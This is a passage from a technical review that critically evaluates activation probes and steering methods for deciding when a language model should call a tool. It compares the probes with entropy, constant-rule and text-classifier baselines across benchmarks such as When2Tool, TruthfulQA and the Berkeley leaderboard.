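None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The probes also had little training data, about 1,000 steps in total for the three models, and Bhandari and Lingthep mostly fitted a separate probe for each step of a run. The results therefore don't show that probes are worse in general, but they do show that entropy is a baseline that a probe on finished calls should have to beat. Yeats and colleagues don't make this comparison.

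Entropy may be a poor signal for unnecessary calls in particular, because these calls can be easy to write. Entropy will probably rise when a model writes a date it is uncertain about, but it should stay low when the model sends 12 + 7 to a calculator. Bhandari and Lingthep count calls made after the last reference call as errors, but they pool them with wrong tools and wrong arguments, so the pooled results don't show how well entropy detects unnecessary calls.

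Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic runs would allow a more direct test, because Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unnecessary and 438 necessary calculator calls on the same type of question. Training a probe on the last token of those calls would show whether the finished call adds any information about need beyond what was in the prompt. Comparing the probe with entropy and the length of the numbers would show whether it identifies unnecessary calls better than those simpler measures.

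## Testing a detector on other tasks

A need probe will be used on requests that differ from its training tasks, so a high score on similar tasks doesn't show that it will work in practice. Researchers can make the test harder in stages, from new questions of a familiar type up to an unfamiliar benchmark with no retraining. Two studies have run the hardest version. Sun and colleagues found that a probe still ranked search questions fairly well. Tatsat and Shater report agreement figures on the Berkeley leaderboard, but a rule of always calling a tool would do at least as well.

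| Test | Who ran it for tool need | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of familiar types | Sun and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, Tatsat and Shater | Other questions of the same types |
| New environments of the same kind | Sun and colleagues | Three of the five environments of each kind |
| Longer tasks | Sun and colleagues | Other tasks of the same length |
| New kinds of task | Cheng and colleagues | Other questions from the same dataset |
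| New benchmark, no retraining | Sun and colleagues, Tatsat and Shater | A different benchmark |

The researchers trained a new probe each time they moved to longer tasks or a new kind of task. Their results show that the method works in more than one setting, but not that a probe trained in one setting works in another.

### New environments of the same kind

For each of When2Tool's three kinds of need, Sun and colleagues trained a probe on three of the five single-step environments and tested it on all five. When they plot accuracy against the number of tool calls, this probe's curve stays close to that of a probe trained on every environment. They conclude that the probe learns general signals rather than shortcuts that work in only one environment.

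The test is easier than it sounds, because 60% of the test tasks came from environments used in training. If accuracy fell by 10 points in the two new environments and stayed the same in the other three, overall accuracy would drop by only 4 points. Sun and colleagues don't report separate scores for the new environments, or an AUROC.

The curves also measure the model's final answers, which it gave after the researchers used the probe's output to choose the opening sentence of each reply. A model can ignore that sentence, and Llama-3.3-70B mostly did. Its accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2% at every threshold of the ordinary probe, so a much worse probe might have produced nearly the same curve.

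Environments of one kind also share surface cues, such as the made-up events, games and ciphers in the hard knowledge tasks. A probe that learned such a cue in three environments could use it in the other two. A better test would leave out a whole kind, for example by training on When2Tool's 600 computation and execution tasks and testing on its 750 knowledge tasks.

### Longer tasks and changed conditions

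The probes retrained on When2Tool's three-step tasks, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97, were also much more accurate than a constant rule for at least two models. When the prompt forbade tools, Qwen3-4B made only 13 calls on the 450 test tasks and still solved 75.9% of them, so answering "no tool required" every time would be right about 76% of the time. The probe was right 94.7% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the same comparison gives about 70% for the constant rule and 87.3% for the probe. (The other models made too many calls despite the instruction for this estimate to be reliable.)

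These probes read the hidden state once, before the first step, and predict whether the model will fail the whole task. On a long run, a detector must read the state again at each decision point, when the context also contains earlier tool calls and their results. Sun and colleagues didn't test their single-step probe in that setting.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with probes that detect wrong answers to sums. The researchers trained the probes on isolated sums, then applied them without retraining to sums inside structured chains of reasoning. Accuracy was around 85%, nearly the same as for probes trained on the chains. This is encouraging, but the model was doing the same operation in both settings. A need probe would have to work when the reason for calling a tool changes as results come in.

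*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes on Google's Gemini perform poorly on long contexts and on conversations of several turns. Those probes weren't detecting whether a tool was needed, but a probe trained to detect that on single questions could easily have the same problem at the twentieth step of a run.

A probe can also do worse than simpler signals when the tasks stay familiar but the conditions around them change. Bhandari and Lingthep trained their tool-error probes on ordinary runs and tested them under four conditions, some adversarial, on 96 groups of AgentDojo tasks. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-14B in a condition they call "system override", where the entropy of the call, the average probability of its tokens, and the agreement between repeated answers all did better than the probe. Six of these comparisons were still significant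 after correction for multiple testing, whereas none of the differences between probe and entropy was on ordinary runs.

### Arithmetic and factual questions

Cheng and colleagues found that the need for a tool was easier to detect from a model's internal states in arithmetic than in TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, probes did reasonably well only for the two Llama models, and only in the middle and late layers near the end of the question. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast between the two tasks.

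The contrast in the probes' error rates is clearer when we compare them with the error rates of a rule that never calls a tool. The table compares the two models for which Cheng and colleagues give held-out error rates. The figures for never calling cover each full dataset.

| Model and task | Errors, never calling | Errors, need probe | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 9.4% | 35% |
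| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 26.3% | 19.9% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 40.6% | 14.8% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 27.9% | 15.9% | 43% |

Llama's two probes have similar error rates, but the arithmetic task was harder because its two labels were closer to evenly split. For both models, the probe reduces the constant rule's error rate by a larger fraction on arithmetic than on the other task.

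Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the contrast is that difficulty is visible in an arithmetic expression but not in a factual question. If this is right, a classifier given only the text should do well on arithmetic and badly on TruthfulQA, but they don't report results for one.

Their arithmetic problems also come from 13 templates, such as short subtractions, three-digit multiplications and chains of up to 39 one-digit numbers. A random 30% of the problems formed the test set, so the probe had almost certainly trained on every template. It could do well by learning how often the model fails on each template and recognising which template a problem came from. Leaving one template at a time out of training, then testing the probe on it, would check for this.

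The contrast has two other possible explanations. The arithmetic probes had about five times as many training examples as the TruthfulQA probes, and retraining them on an equally small set would show how much this matters. TruthfulQA is also an unusual set of factual questions, designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. A model may process a familiar falsehood much as it processes a fact. If so, a probe would have little to detect, and might do better on ordinary trivia.

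Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this last possibility in *No Answer Needed*. They trained probes on models from three open families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to predict from the question alone whether a model's answer would be correct. This is close to the one-attempt rule for tool need with the labels reversed. Probes trained on general trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. The probes did worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

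Arithmetic also differs from other tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which uses probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" states in chains of reasoning. The researchers tested the probe for each of 25 tasks on the other 24. For both models, 587 of the 600 pairs scored above chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types, but only 0.55 to 0.60 from arithmetic to other types. Scoring above chance on other tasks therefore doesn't show that a probe is accurate enough to use on them.

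Neither study measures tool need, but together they suggest that a probe trained to detect when a model needs a calculator may be poor at detecting when it needs a search. Cheng and colleagues could check this with the data they already have by testing each arithmetic probe on TruthfulQA and each TruthfulQA probe on arithmetic.

### Search questions without retraining

Sun and colleagues took the probe they had trained on When2Tool for Qwen3-4B and applied it unchanged to six sets of open-ended questions that the model could answer with or without a search. Some ask for one fact, and others require the model to link several. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of each set and tested both probes on the other half. Each test had 250 questions, except Bamboogle's, which had 63. The table gives AUROC, sorted from the unchanged probe's best result to its worst.

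| Question set | Probe trained on the set | When2Tool probe, unchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.787 | -0.048 |
| HotpotQA | 0.798 | 0.742 | -0.056 |
| NQ | 0.746 | 0.731 | -0.015 |
| MuSiQue | 0.640 | 0.695 | +0.055 |
| Bamboogle | 0.802 | 0.675 | -0.127 |

The unchanged probe averages 0.74 and the retrained probes average 0.77. Guessing would score 0.5, so the unchanged probe keeps about 88% of the retrained probes' advantage over guessing. This is the best evidence so far that a need probe can work on a new benchmark.

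All of these scores are well below the 0.948 that the same probe reached on When2Tool, probably more because of the questions than because of the move to a new benchmark. When2Tool mixes very different tasks, such as 20 + 20 and questions about invented treaties, which makes them easy to rank. The questions within one search set are much more alike, so even a probe trained on them does worse.

A third of When2Tool's single-step training tasks test knowledge, such as capitals and historical dates, so factual questions weren't entirely new to the probe. Sun and colleagues tested only one model, and they don't report how well a question's length or wording would predict whether a tool is needed. The smaller differences may also be due to chance. Qwen3-4B answered only 8.8% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when the prompt forbade searching, so that test probably has only about 22 questions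 that require no search.

AUROC also doesn't show how well a particular threshold works. With searching forbidden, the model got 53.2% of the TriviaQA questions right, so the share of questions that require a search seems to vary across the sets from roughly half to more than nine in ten. A threshold that works well on TriviaQA may therefore work badly on MuSiQue. Sun and colleagues don't report error rates for the unchanged probe at its original threshold, and the savings in search calls they report for these sets come from the retrained probes.

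### From Nemotron to the Berkeley leaderboard

Tatsat and Shater trained on Nemotron and tested on multi-step tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, without retraining the probe or recalibrating its threshold. The sparse-feature probe agreed with the reference labels on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 77.7% for Gemma 3 27B. They conclude that the probe "remains aligned" with the need for a tool on the new benchmark, but add that its threshold needs recalibrating.

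These figures mean little without the share of steps that require a tool. That share is about 88%, according to the earlier estimate from the models' error rates (87.7% from GPT-OSS's and 87.6% from Gemma's). The estimate assumes that each model's missed-call, unnecessary-call and total mismatch rates cover the same steps, and that the mismatch rate counts only whether the model called a tool. The two models' nearly identical results make these assumptions plausible. If the probes were also tested on these steps, always answering "tool required" would agree with the labels about 88% of the time.

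| Detector | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Always "tool required" | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| Probe on sparse features | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| Probe on raw hidden states | 84.7% | 81.9% |

Three of the four probes do worse than the constant rule, and the fourth matches it, so the agreement figures alone don't show that the probes transferred.

They don't show that the probes failed, either. Suppose 877 of 1,000 steps require a tool. The two detectors below have the same agreement, but only the second, which is invented, can distinguish steps that require a tool from steps that don't.

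| Detector | Needs detected | False alarms | Agreement | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tool required" | 877 of 877 | 123 of 123 | 87.7% | 0 |
| Selective probe | 816 of 877 | 62 of 123 | 87.7% | 0.43 |

There is some reason to suspect that the real GPT-OSS probe is closer to the first. On held-out Nemotron steps, it detected 74% of needs and gave a correct "no tool" on 77% of the other steps. If it had kept exactly these rates on the leaderboard, its agreement would have been

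$$0.877 \cdot 0.74 + 0.123 \cdot 0.77 \approx 0.74$$

So a probe that transferred perfectly would have scored about 74%. The actual probe scored 87.7%, which means it must have detected at least 86% of the cases that needed a tool. Either these cases are easier to detect on the leaderboard, or the probe's scores are higher there whether or not a tool is needed, and it outputs "tool required" too often.

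The only leaderboard episode that Tatsat and Shater print fits the second explanation but can't confirm it. The episode is a trading task whose five steps score 0.997, 0.957, 0.969, 0.767 and 0.820. Only five of the 32 steps in their two Nemotron conversations score 0.767 or higher. But all five trading steps require a tool, so high scores are correct. Scores on the steps that require no tool would show whether the second explanation is right.

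For Gemma, the figures do set limits on the probe's errors. The probe disagreed with the labels on 22.3% of steps, but only 12.4% of steps required no tool. Even if it was wrong on all of those, it missed at least 11% of the steps that did require one, and it may have missed as many as 25%. Gemma missed only 0.2% of the necessary calls, so a monitor that treated low need scores as warnings of unnecessary calls would flag at least 11% of the calls that Gemma was right to make.

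Tatsat and Shater say that the probe transfers best as a detector of missed calls. They don't report how many of GPT-OSS's missed calls on the leaderboard it flagged, so the direct evidence for this use comes from the Nemotron replay. They also interpret the mixed ranking of raw and sparse probes as consistent with both keeping useful information. But when 88% of steps require a tool, a probe can raise its agreement just by outputting "tool required" more often, so the ranking doesn't show which probe is better at distinguishing steps that need a tool from those that don't.

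The risk probe transferred badly. Its agreement with the labels fell from 90.3% to 46.6% for GPT-OSS and from 88.5% to 43.7% for Gemma. In the trading episode it rated all five steps high-risk, including an account lookup, although the labels were one high-risk, two medium and two low. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels, since the researchers had to guess how the leaderboard's tools fit the risk levels they had made for Nemotron.

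### Larger and proprietary models

The models in these tests are fairly small and date from 2024 and 2025. The test of the unchanged probe on search questions used only Qwen3-4B, and the Nemotron probes used GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Studies that did not change benchmarks included larger models. Sun and colleagues tested models up to Llama-3.3-70B, Cheng and colleagues up to Llama-3.1-70B, and Wu, Lee and colleagues up to a model with 120 billion parameters.

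None of these studies trained a need probe on a proprietary model, although developers can probe their own models, as Google has done with Gemini. Yeats and colleagues tested whether error probes generalise to new types of error, but they used only one benchmark. They warn that their findings may not hold for proprietary models, longer contexts, multi-turn conversations, or tools with ambiguous descriptions. The last three are common in real use.

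A stronger model would at least require new labels. If a step counts as needing a tool when the model fails without one, a model that fails less often needs tools on fewer steps, so some labels used to train the older model's probe would be wrong for the stronger model. A larger share of alerts would also be false, because fewer steps would require a tool.

### A test protocol

A developer who wants to know whether a need probe will work on other tasks could test it as follows:

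1. Choose the layer, token position and threshold using the training data, and don't change them afterwards.
2. Leave whole task types out of training, one at a time, and score the probe only on the type left out.
3. Score "always call" and "never call" on the same steps.
4. Train a text-only classifier on the same labels and test it on the same steps.
5. Do the same with a classifier that uses the model's confidence.
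6. Report the share of needs the probe fails to detect and the share of no-tool steps on which it gives a false alarm. Give both rates separately for steps where the model called a tool and steps where it answered directly.
7. Check calibration, meaning that about 80% of the steps with scores near 0.8 should require a tool.

The text-only classifier is easy to build. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, describes a good method, which is to count how often each word occurs in a prompt, give less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fit a logistic regression to the result. The paper also tests pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and the prompt's length alone, then uses the best of these as the baseline.

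Such classifiers can perform almost as well as a probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier detected sycophantic replies from Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions. The probe on hidden states scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the classifier for Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama-3.1-8B.

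Comparing a need probe with a text classifier is most informative on unfamiliar tasks, where word-count classifiers tend to be less accurate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a word-count classifier for toxic text fell from an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar data to 0.71 on data from a different source. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a probe trained on synthetic conversations did much better on other datasets than a word-count classifier trained on the same conversations. If a need probe still outperforms the text classifier when the task type changes, it's probably using more than the wording.

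The confidence baseline is necessary because the evidence on whether probes outperform it is mixed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes beat stated confidence on unfamiliar factual questions, while Bhandari and Lingthep found no consistent advantage over entropy and similar signals. The signals are also worth testing together, because in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, combining the probe with another monitor often worked better than using either alone.

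The test needs enough examples of both labels. Only about 123 of 1,000 leaderboard steps would require no tool, so a measured false-alarm rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows how misleading a small test can be. The paper tested probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem, after choosing the best layer and token position on validation data. For GPT-OSS 20B, the score rose from 0.850 in validation to 0.860 on 5,000 test problems from one dataset, but fell from 0.761 to 0.286 on 30 test problems from another.

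Calibration can fail even when a probe transfers perfectly, because the right score depends on how common tool need is. About 51.5% of the Nemotron test steps required a tool, compared with about 87.7% on the Berkeley leaderboard. If nothing else changed, each score's odds, $p/(1 - p)$, should be multiplied by

$$\frac{0.877 / 0.123}{0.515 / 0.485} \approx 6.7$$

A Nemotron score of 0.5 would then correspond to a probability of 0.87 on the leaderboard, and a score of 0.13 would correspond to 0.5. This correction works only if the probe's scores have the same distribution on both benchmarks among steps that require a tool, and also among steps that don't. The trading scores suggest that this assumption may not hold, because they are already high and the correction would raise them further. A developer would do better to label a few hundred steps from the new setting, recalibrate on half of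 them, and test on the rest.

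## Acting on a warning

After a warning, an application can ask a person to review the step, force or block the tool call, or push the model towards a different choice. The automatic methods can avoid many tool calls and bring a model's actions much closer to the labels. But a constant rule or an ordinary prompt sometimes does nearly as well, and an intervention that corrects many decisions can also make many right ones wrong.

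### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that a model is about to answer directly, and that the probability that the step needs a tool is $p$. Forcing a call costs $c_f$ if the warning is a false alarm. Letting the answer stand costs $c_m$ if the model is missing a call. On average, forcing costs $(1-p)\,c_f$ and doing nothing costs $p\,c_m$, so forcing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed call has a loss of 9, the threshold for forcing a call is 0.1. When the probability that the call is needed is $p = 0.2$, forcing it has an expected loss of 0.8 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.8. Most calls forced near the threshold will be unnecessary, which is acceptable because a missed call is nine times as bad. For a tool that issues refunds, the losses might be reversed, and the threshold would be 0.9.

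Sending the step to a person changes the calculation, because a review adds the same loss whether or not the warning is right. If a review counts as a loss of 3, a missed call counts as a loss of 9, and the reviewer always spots the error, a review is worthwhile when the probability of a missed call, $p$, is above 3/9, or 0.33.

The formula requires calibrated scores, and a score can be calibrated over all steps without being calibrated for the steps that matter. By the earlier estimates for GPT-OSS 20B on Nemotron, about 52% of all steps required a tool, but only 28% of the steps where the model answered directly did. If the need score is equally informative whatever the model does next, the odds of need among direct answers are lower by a factor of

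$$\frac{343/865}{1{,}003/937} \approx 0.37$$

The score would then have to be about 0.23 before the real probability of a missed call reached 0.1. The correction for unnecessary calls goes the other way and is much larger. GPT-OSS made about 660 necessary calls and 72 unnecessary ones, so when it is about to call a tool, a score of 0.1 corresponds to roughly an even chance that the call is necessary. An application that blocked calls at that score would often block ones the agent needed.

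### Writing the first sentence of the reply

Sun and colleagues turned their need probe into a controller called Probe&Prefill. If the probe's score is above the threshold, the application starts the model's reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." If the score is below the threshold, the application starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite.

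Under the rule just described, a developer who wants to skip more tool calls must raise the threshold, although the paper's text says that a lower threshold skips more. The paper's own results confirm that the text is wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut Qwen3-4B's calls on 2,250 single-step tasks from 2,216 to 657, and its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 74.7%.

At a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced tool calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The prompt that describes tools as expensive saved about as many calls per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Results varied widely between models, though.

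| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill | Change in points | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | +0.1 | -21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | -0.7 | -38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | -1.3 | -45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | -4.0 | -52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | -9.8 | -36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | +5.2 | -34% |

The Qwen results are good, and a lower threshold makes them better. At 0.3, the four models made 7% to 38% fewer calls than with the ordinary prompt, while their accuracy changed by between -0.9 and +1.2 points. (These thresholds aren't probabilities that the cost formula can use directly. Sun and colleagues halve the probe's weighted sum first, so their 0.1 corresponds to a score of about 0.01 without this step.)

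The added sentence itself seems to disrupt Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because the model continues in prose after announcing a call, as it did when told to reason first. The probe's mistakes don't explain most of the loss, since accuracy was only 69.2% even at a threshold of 0.1, where most tasks get the sentence in favour of a tool. Sun and colleagues also tried a "hard" version that starts the reply with the opening characters of either a tool call or a final answer, which forces the model to do one or the other. With this version and a threshold of 0.3, Llama-3.1-8B made 20% fewer calls than with the ordinary prompt, and its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

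Llama-3.3-70B's gain is also hard to attribute to the probe. Its accuracy barely changed with the threshold, and its number of calls ranged only from 2,976 to 2,804. Which of the two sentences this model gets therefore hardly matters, although getting one clearly does. Giving every task the same sentence would show whether the probe contributes anything, but Sun and colleagues don't report that test. The hard version, which forces the model to follow the probe, reduced its accuracy to 56.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Part of that drop may come from making the model write its final answer without any working first.

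On the three-step tasks, the method also added missing calls. At the best threshold for each model, Llama-3.3-70B made 82% more calls and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B made 35% more and rose from 40.2% to 60.2%. The extra calls again don't fully explain the gain, because a prompt that made tools mandatory led Llama-3.1-8B to make nearly as many calls (1,288 compared with 1,361) but its accuracy reached only 42.4%. Either the probe prompted calls where they were more useful, or the opening sentence changed how the model worked.

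Sun and colleagues also report that Probe&Prefill saved up to 56% of searches on six sets of open-ended questions, using a probe retrained on each set. Their summary compares the method with whichever prompt had the highest accuracy on each set. Comparing it with the prompt that makes tool use mandatory is more informative, because that prompt saved just as many searches. Each cell gives accuracy and the total number of searches.

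| Question set | Ordinary prompt | Mandatory tool use | Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 44.8%, 263 | 44.8%, 252 | 42.0%, 248 |
| TriviaQA | 69.6%, 344 | 68.8%, 289 | 69.2%, 275 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0%, 802 | 26.0%, 367 | 28.8%, 404 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4%, 670 | 36.0%, 312 | 39.2%, 297 |
| Bamboogle | 25.4%, 188 | 30.2%, 78 | 34.9%, 87 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6%, 829 | 20.4%, 362 | 20.4%, 431 |

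Across all six sets, the mandatory prompt reduced searches by 46% and Probe&Prefill by 44%. Probe&Prefill's accuracy was higher on four sets, by at most 5 points, but Sun and colleagues picked its threshold for each set after seeing the results. Each set had at most 250 questions, so the rest of the advantage could be due to chance. It isn't clear why telling a model that it must search makes it search less, but a developer can try the mandatory prompt without training anything.

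Fine-tuning didn't reliably reduce tool calls in Sun and colleagues' tests. Full training on 900 examples cut Qwen3-1.7B's calls by 18%, but Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B made slightly more calls. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B's calls still rose slightly, and its accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The examples were based on the model's own failures and showed when to call a tool and when to answer directly. Imitating such examples therefore seems to be a weak way to learn the decision. Sun and colleagues rightly say that other training objectives might do better.

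### Forcing or blocking the call

Cheng and colleagues use their need probe, instead of the model's own choice, to determine whether a tool is called. When the probe predicts that a tool is necessary, the application forces the marker that opens a tool call. When it predicts that no tool is necessary, the application blocks that marker, so the model has to answer directly. Any remaining mismatch between when tools are needed and when they are called is therefore due to the probe's errors.

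For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, mismatch with the labels fell from 41.58% to 9.42%. Blocking every call, which requires no probe, would have achieved much of this reduction, leaving a mismatch of about 14.5%. The last column shows how much of each reduction the constant rule would have achieved.

| Model and task | Before | Probe decides | Never call | Share of the reduction from never calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
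| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% | 14.5% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 19.92% | 26.3% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% | 40.6% | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 15.85% | 27.9% | 6% |

(The figures for never calling a tool come from the full datasets and the others from the held-out 30%, so the shares are approximate.) The probe therefore contributed least to the most impressive reduction in the paper. The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is much better, because never calling a tool would barely help on TruthfulQA and would make arithmetic slightly worse.

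Mismatch also counts both errors equally, whereas the earlier example gave a missed call a weight of 9 and an unnecessary one a weight of 1. Out of every 100 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B originally missed 3.5 calls and made 38.2 unnecessary ones, for a weighted total of about 70. Never calling the tool would remove most of the mismatch, but it would miss 14.5 calls and nearly double the weighted total, to about 130.

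The same could be true of the probe. It makes 9.4 errors per 100 problems, but Cheng and colleagues don't say how many of those are missed calls. If more than about 7.5 are, forced decoding is worse than leaving the model alone. A lower threshold would probably fix this, but they report only one setting. They also don't report whether the models' final answers improved. Forcing a call may not be enough to improve them, because the model still has to write the correct arguments.

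### Steering towards or away from a call

Steering leaves the final decision to the model. It can target individual decisions if a method chooses, for each input, whether to steer toward or away from a call. Otherwise, it shifts the overall rate of calls.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, describe a method of the first kind. ASA, short for Activation Steering Adapter, reads the last prompt token's hidden state at one layer. One small classifier uses it to identify the type of task (mathematics, code, search or translation). A need probe for that type then gives a score $p$, and ASA changes the hidden state once, before the reply starts:

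$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{type}} + \beta\, v_{\text{all}}), \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } p < 1 - \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The vector $v_{\text{all}}$ points from the average hidden state of tasks that need no tool to the average for tasks that need one, and $v_{\text{type}}$ is the same vector computed within one type of task. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The gate $g$ makes ASA push towards a call when the probe gives a high probability that the task needs one, push away when the probability is low, and do nothing when it is in between.

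For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's rates match a test set with 96 tasks of each kind, which gives these counts:

| Condition | Calls on 96 tasks that needed a tool | Calls on 96 tasks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 |
| ASA | 34 | 5 |
| ASA with a random direction | 10 | 8 |
| ASA without the gate | 35 | 48 |

ASA tripled the number of necessary calls and cut the unnecessary ones by about two thirds. The gate is essential because without it, the push produced more calls on tasks that needed no tool than on tasks that did.

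But the model still missed 62 of the 96 necessary calls, and making the push stronger didn't help much beyond half the strength used here. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as their main score, and it rises from 0.18 to 0.50. Always calling a tool would score 0.67, though with 96 unnecessary calls. Their probes also separate the two kinds of task with an AUROC of 0.9996 for this model. If the probes do nearly as well on the test tasks, forcing the call, as Cheng and colleagues did, would have caught almost all the missed calls. Steering leaves most of that information unused. (An AUROC so close to 1 may also mean that the wording gives away which tasks need a tool.)

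With ASA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 72% of necessary tool calls, up from 44%, and slightly fewer unnecessary ones. This result uses the best steering strength for each type of task, so it overstates the method's benefit if those strengths were chosen using the test tasks.

The second kind of steering is applied with the same strength to every question, without a gate. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, rank a few thousand questions by the probability that the model opens its reply with a tool call. They subtract the average hidden state of the lowest-ranked questions from that of the highest-ranked ones, and add a multiple of the difference to every token's hidden state at one layer.

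Steering controls how often a model calls a tool. Without steering, five models called a tool on 7% to 83% of questions. At a strength of -2, all five stopped calling. At +2, four of them called on every question and Qwen3-4B called on 82%. The same vector also suppressed calls to six tools that were not used to build it, including one that sends email. The drawback is that an application that raises the call rate to get more searches may also send more emails.

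Chen and colleagues claim that the extra calls fall "precisely" on questions the model can't answer from memory. This can't be right at the highest rates, because a model that calls a tool on every question also calls it on those it can answer. At moderate strengths, they found that the new calls were more common on questions about obscure people and things. But obscurity is only a proxy for what a model doesn't know, and they don't report how often steering added a call to a question the model had answered correctly.

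Their main accuracy result has a similar weakness. With live searches, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on factual questions rose from 29% to 56%, at about 1.1 searches per question. The questions came from the least popular tenth of the dataset, where a search is nearly always a good idea. A rule that searched once for every question would use about as many searches, but Chen and colleagues compare steering only with prompts. The experiment shows that searching helps on obscure facts, but it provides little evidence on whether steering picks the right questions to search.

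Another of their tests suggests that the vector is not a simple switch for tool calls. Removing each hidden state's component along the vector raised Gemma-4-E4B's call rate from 37% to 90%, because that component is normally negative and removing it has the same effect as a push towards calling. When they set the component to the same high value for every question, Gemma called a tool every time, but Qwen3-4B did so on only 16% of questions. Qwen3-4B's decision evidently depends on more than this one direction.

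### Changing a decision or repairing it

All these methods can change what a model does. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* examines what happens to each decision that an intervention affects. It tests steering on When2Call, where a model can call a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or say that it can't help. With four options, steering can replace one wrong action with another.

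The researchers first find a model's common errors, such as calling a tool when it should have asked for more information. A classifier called a router then looks for signs of each error in the hidden state. When it finds them, the system runs the prompt again and adds a vector meant to correct that particular error. On Phi-3.5-mini, the router fired on 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
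|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |

Steering fixed 107 wrong decisions and broke 52 right ones. This is usually summarized as a net gain of 55 decisions, which would raise accuracy on the 548 test questions from 48% to 58%. The 52 broken decisions were more than half of the right decisions that steering was applied to, and about a fifth of all the decisions the model had got right. The agent is worse off if breaking a right decision does more than about twice as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good.

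Raising the router's threshold doesn't solve this problem. Its confidence was about the same for the decisions that steering broke as for those it didn't, and more than half still broke at a threshold of 0.9. The cost formula relies on a higher score meaning a safer intervention, which wasn't true here.

In one of the paper's examples, steering makes the model ask the user a question instead of searching for flights. This corrects an error if the user never gave a departure city. If the user wants a flight's status, which the available tools can't provide, it replaces one error with another. If the user has already given all the details, searching was correct and steering introduces an error. All three would count as successes if we measured only how many tool calls steering prevented.

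The audit also compares each chosen vector with random vectors of the same size. On Phi-3.5-mini, random vectors gave a net gain of 14, so most of the chosen vector's net gain of 55 came from its direction. On Mistral-7B, the chosen vector gained 12 decisions, while random ones gained 29 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one. An improvement after steering therefore doesn't show that the vector represents anything about tools.

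In three other models, the researchers studied only the error of calling a tool when the model should have said it couldn't help. They set their criteria for a successful repair before seeing the test data, and required the confidence intervals, not just the estimates, to meet them. Qwen3-8B passed. Steering corrected 38 of its 87 errors, turned 14 into different errors, and made none of its 211 correct decisions wrong. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B failed because their results were too uncertain.

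Even the one success is weaker than it looks. The router fired on only 6 of Qwen3-8B's right decisions, so the true rate at which steering breaks such decisions could be as high as 39%. Adjusting the scores of the four possible actions, without changing the hidden states, corrected 37 errors, almost as many as steering. It sent 21 others to a different wrong action, compared with 14 for steering, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

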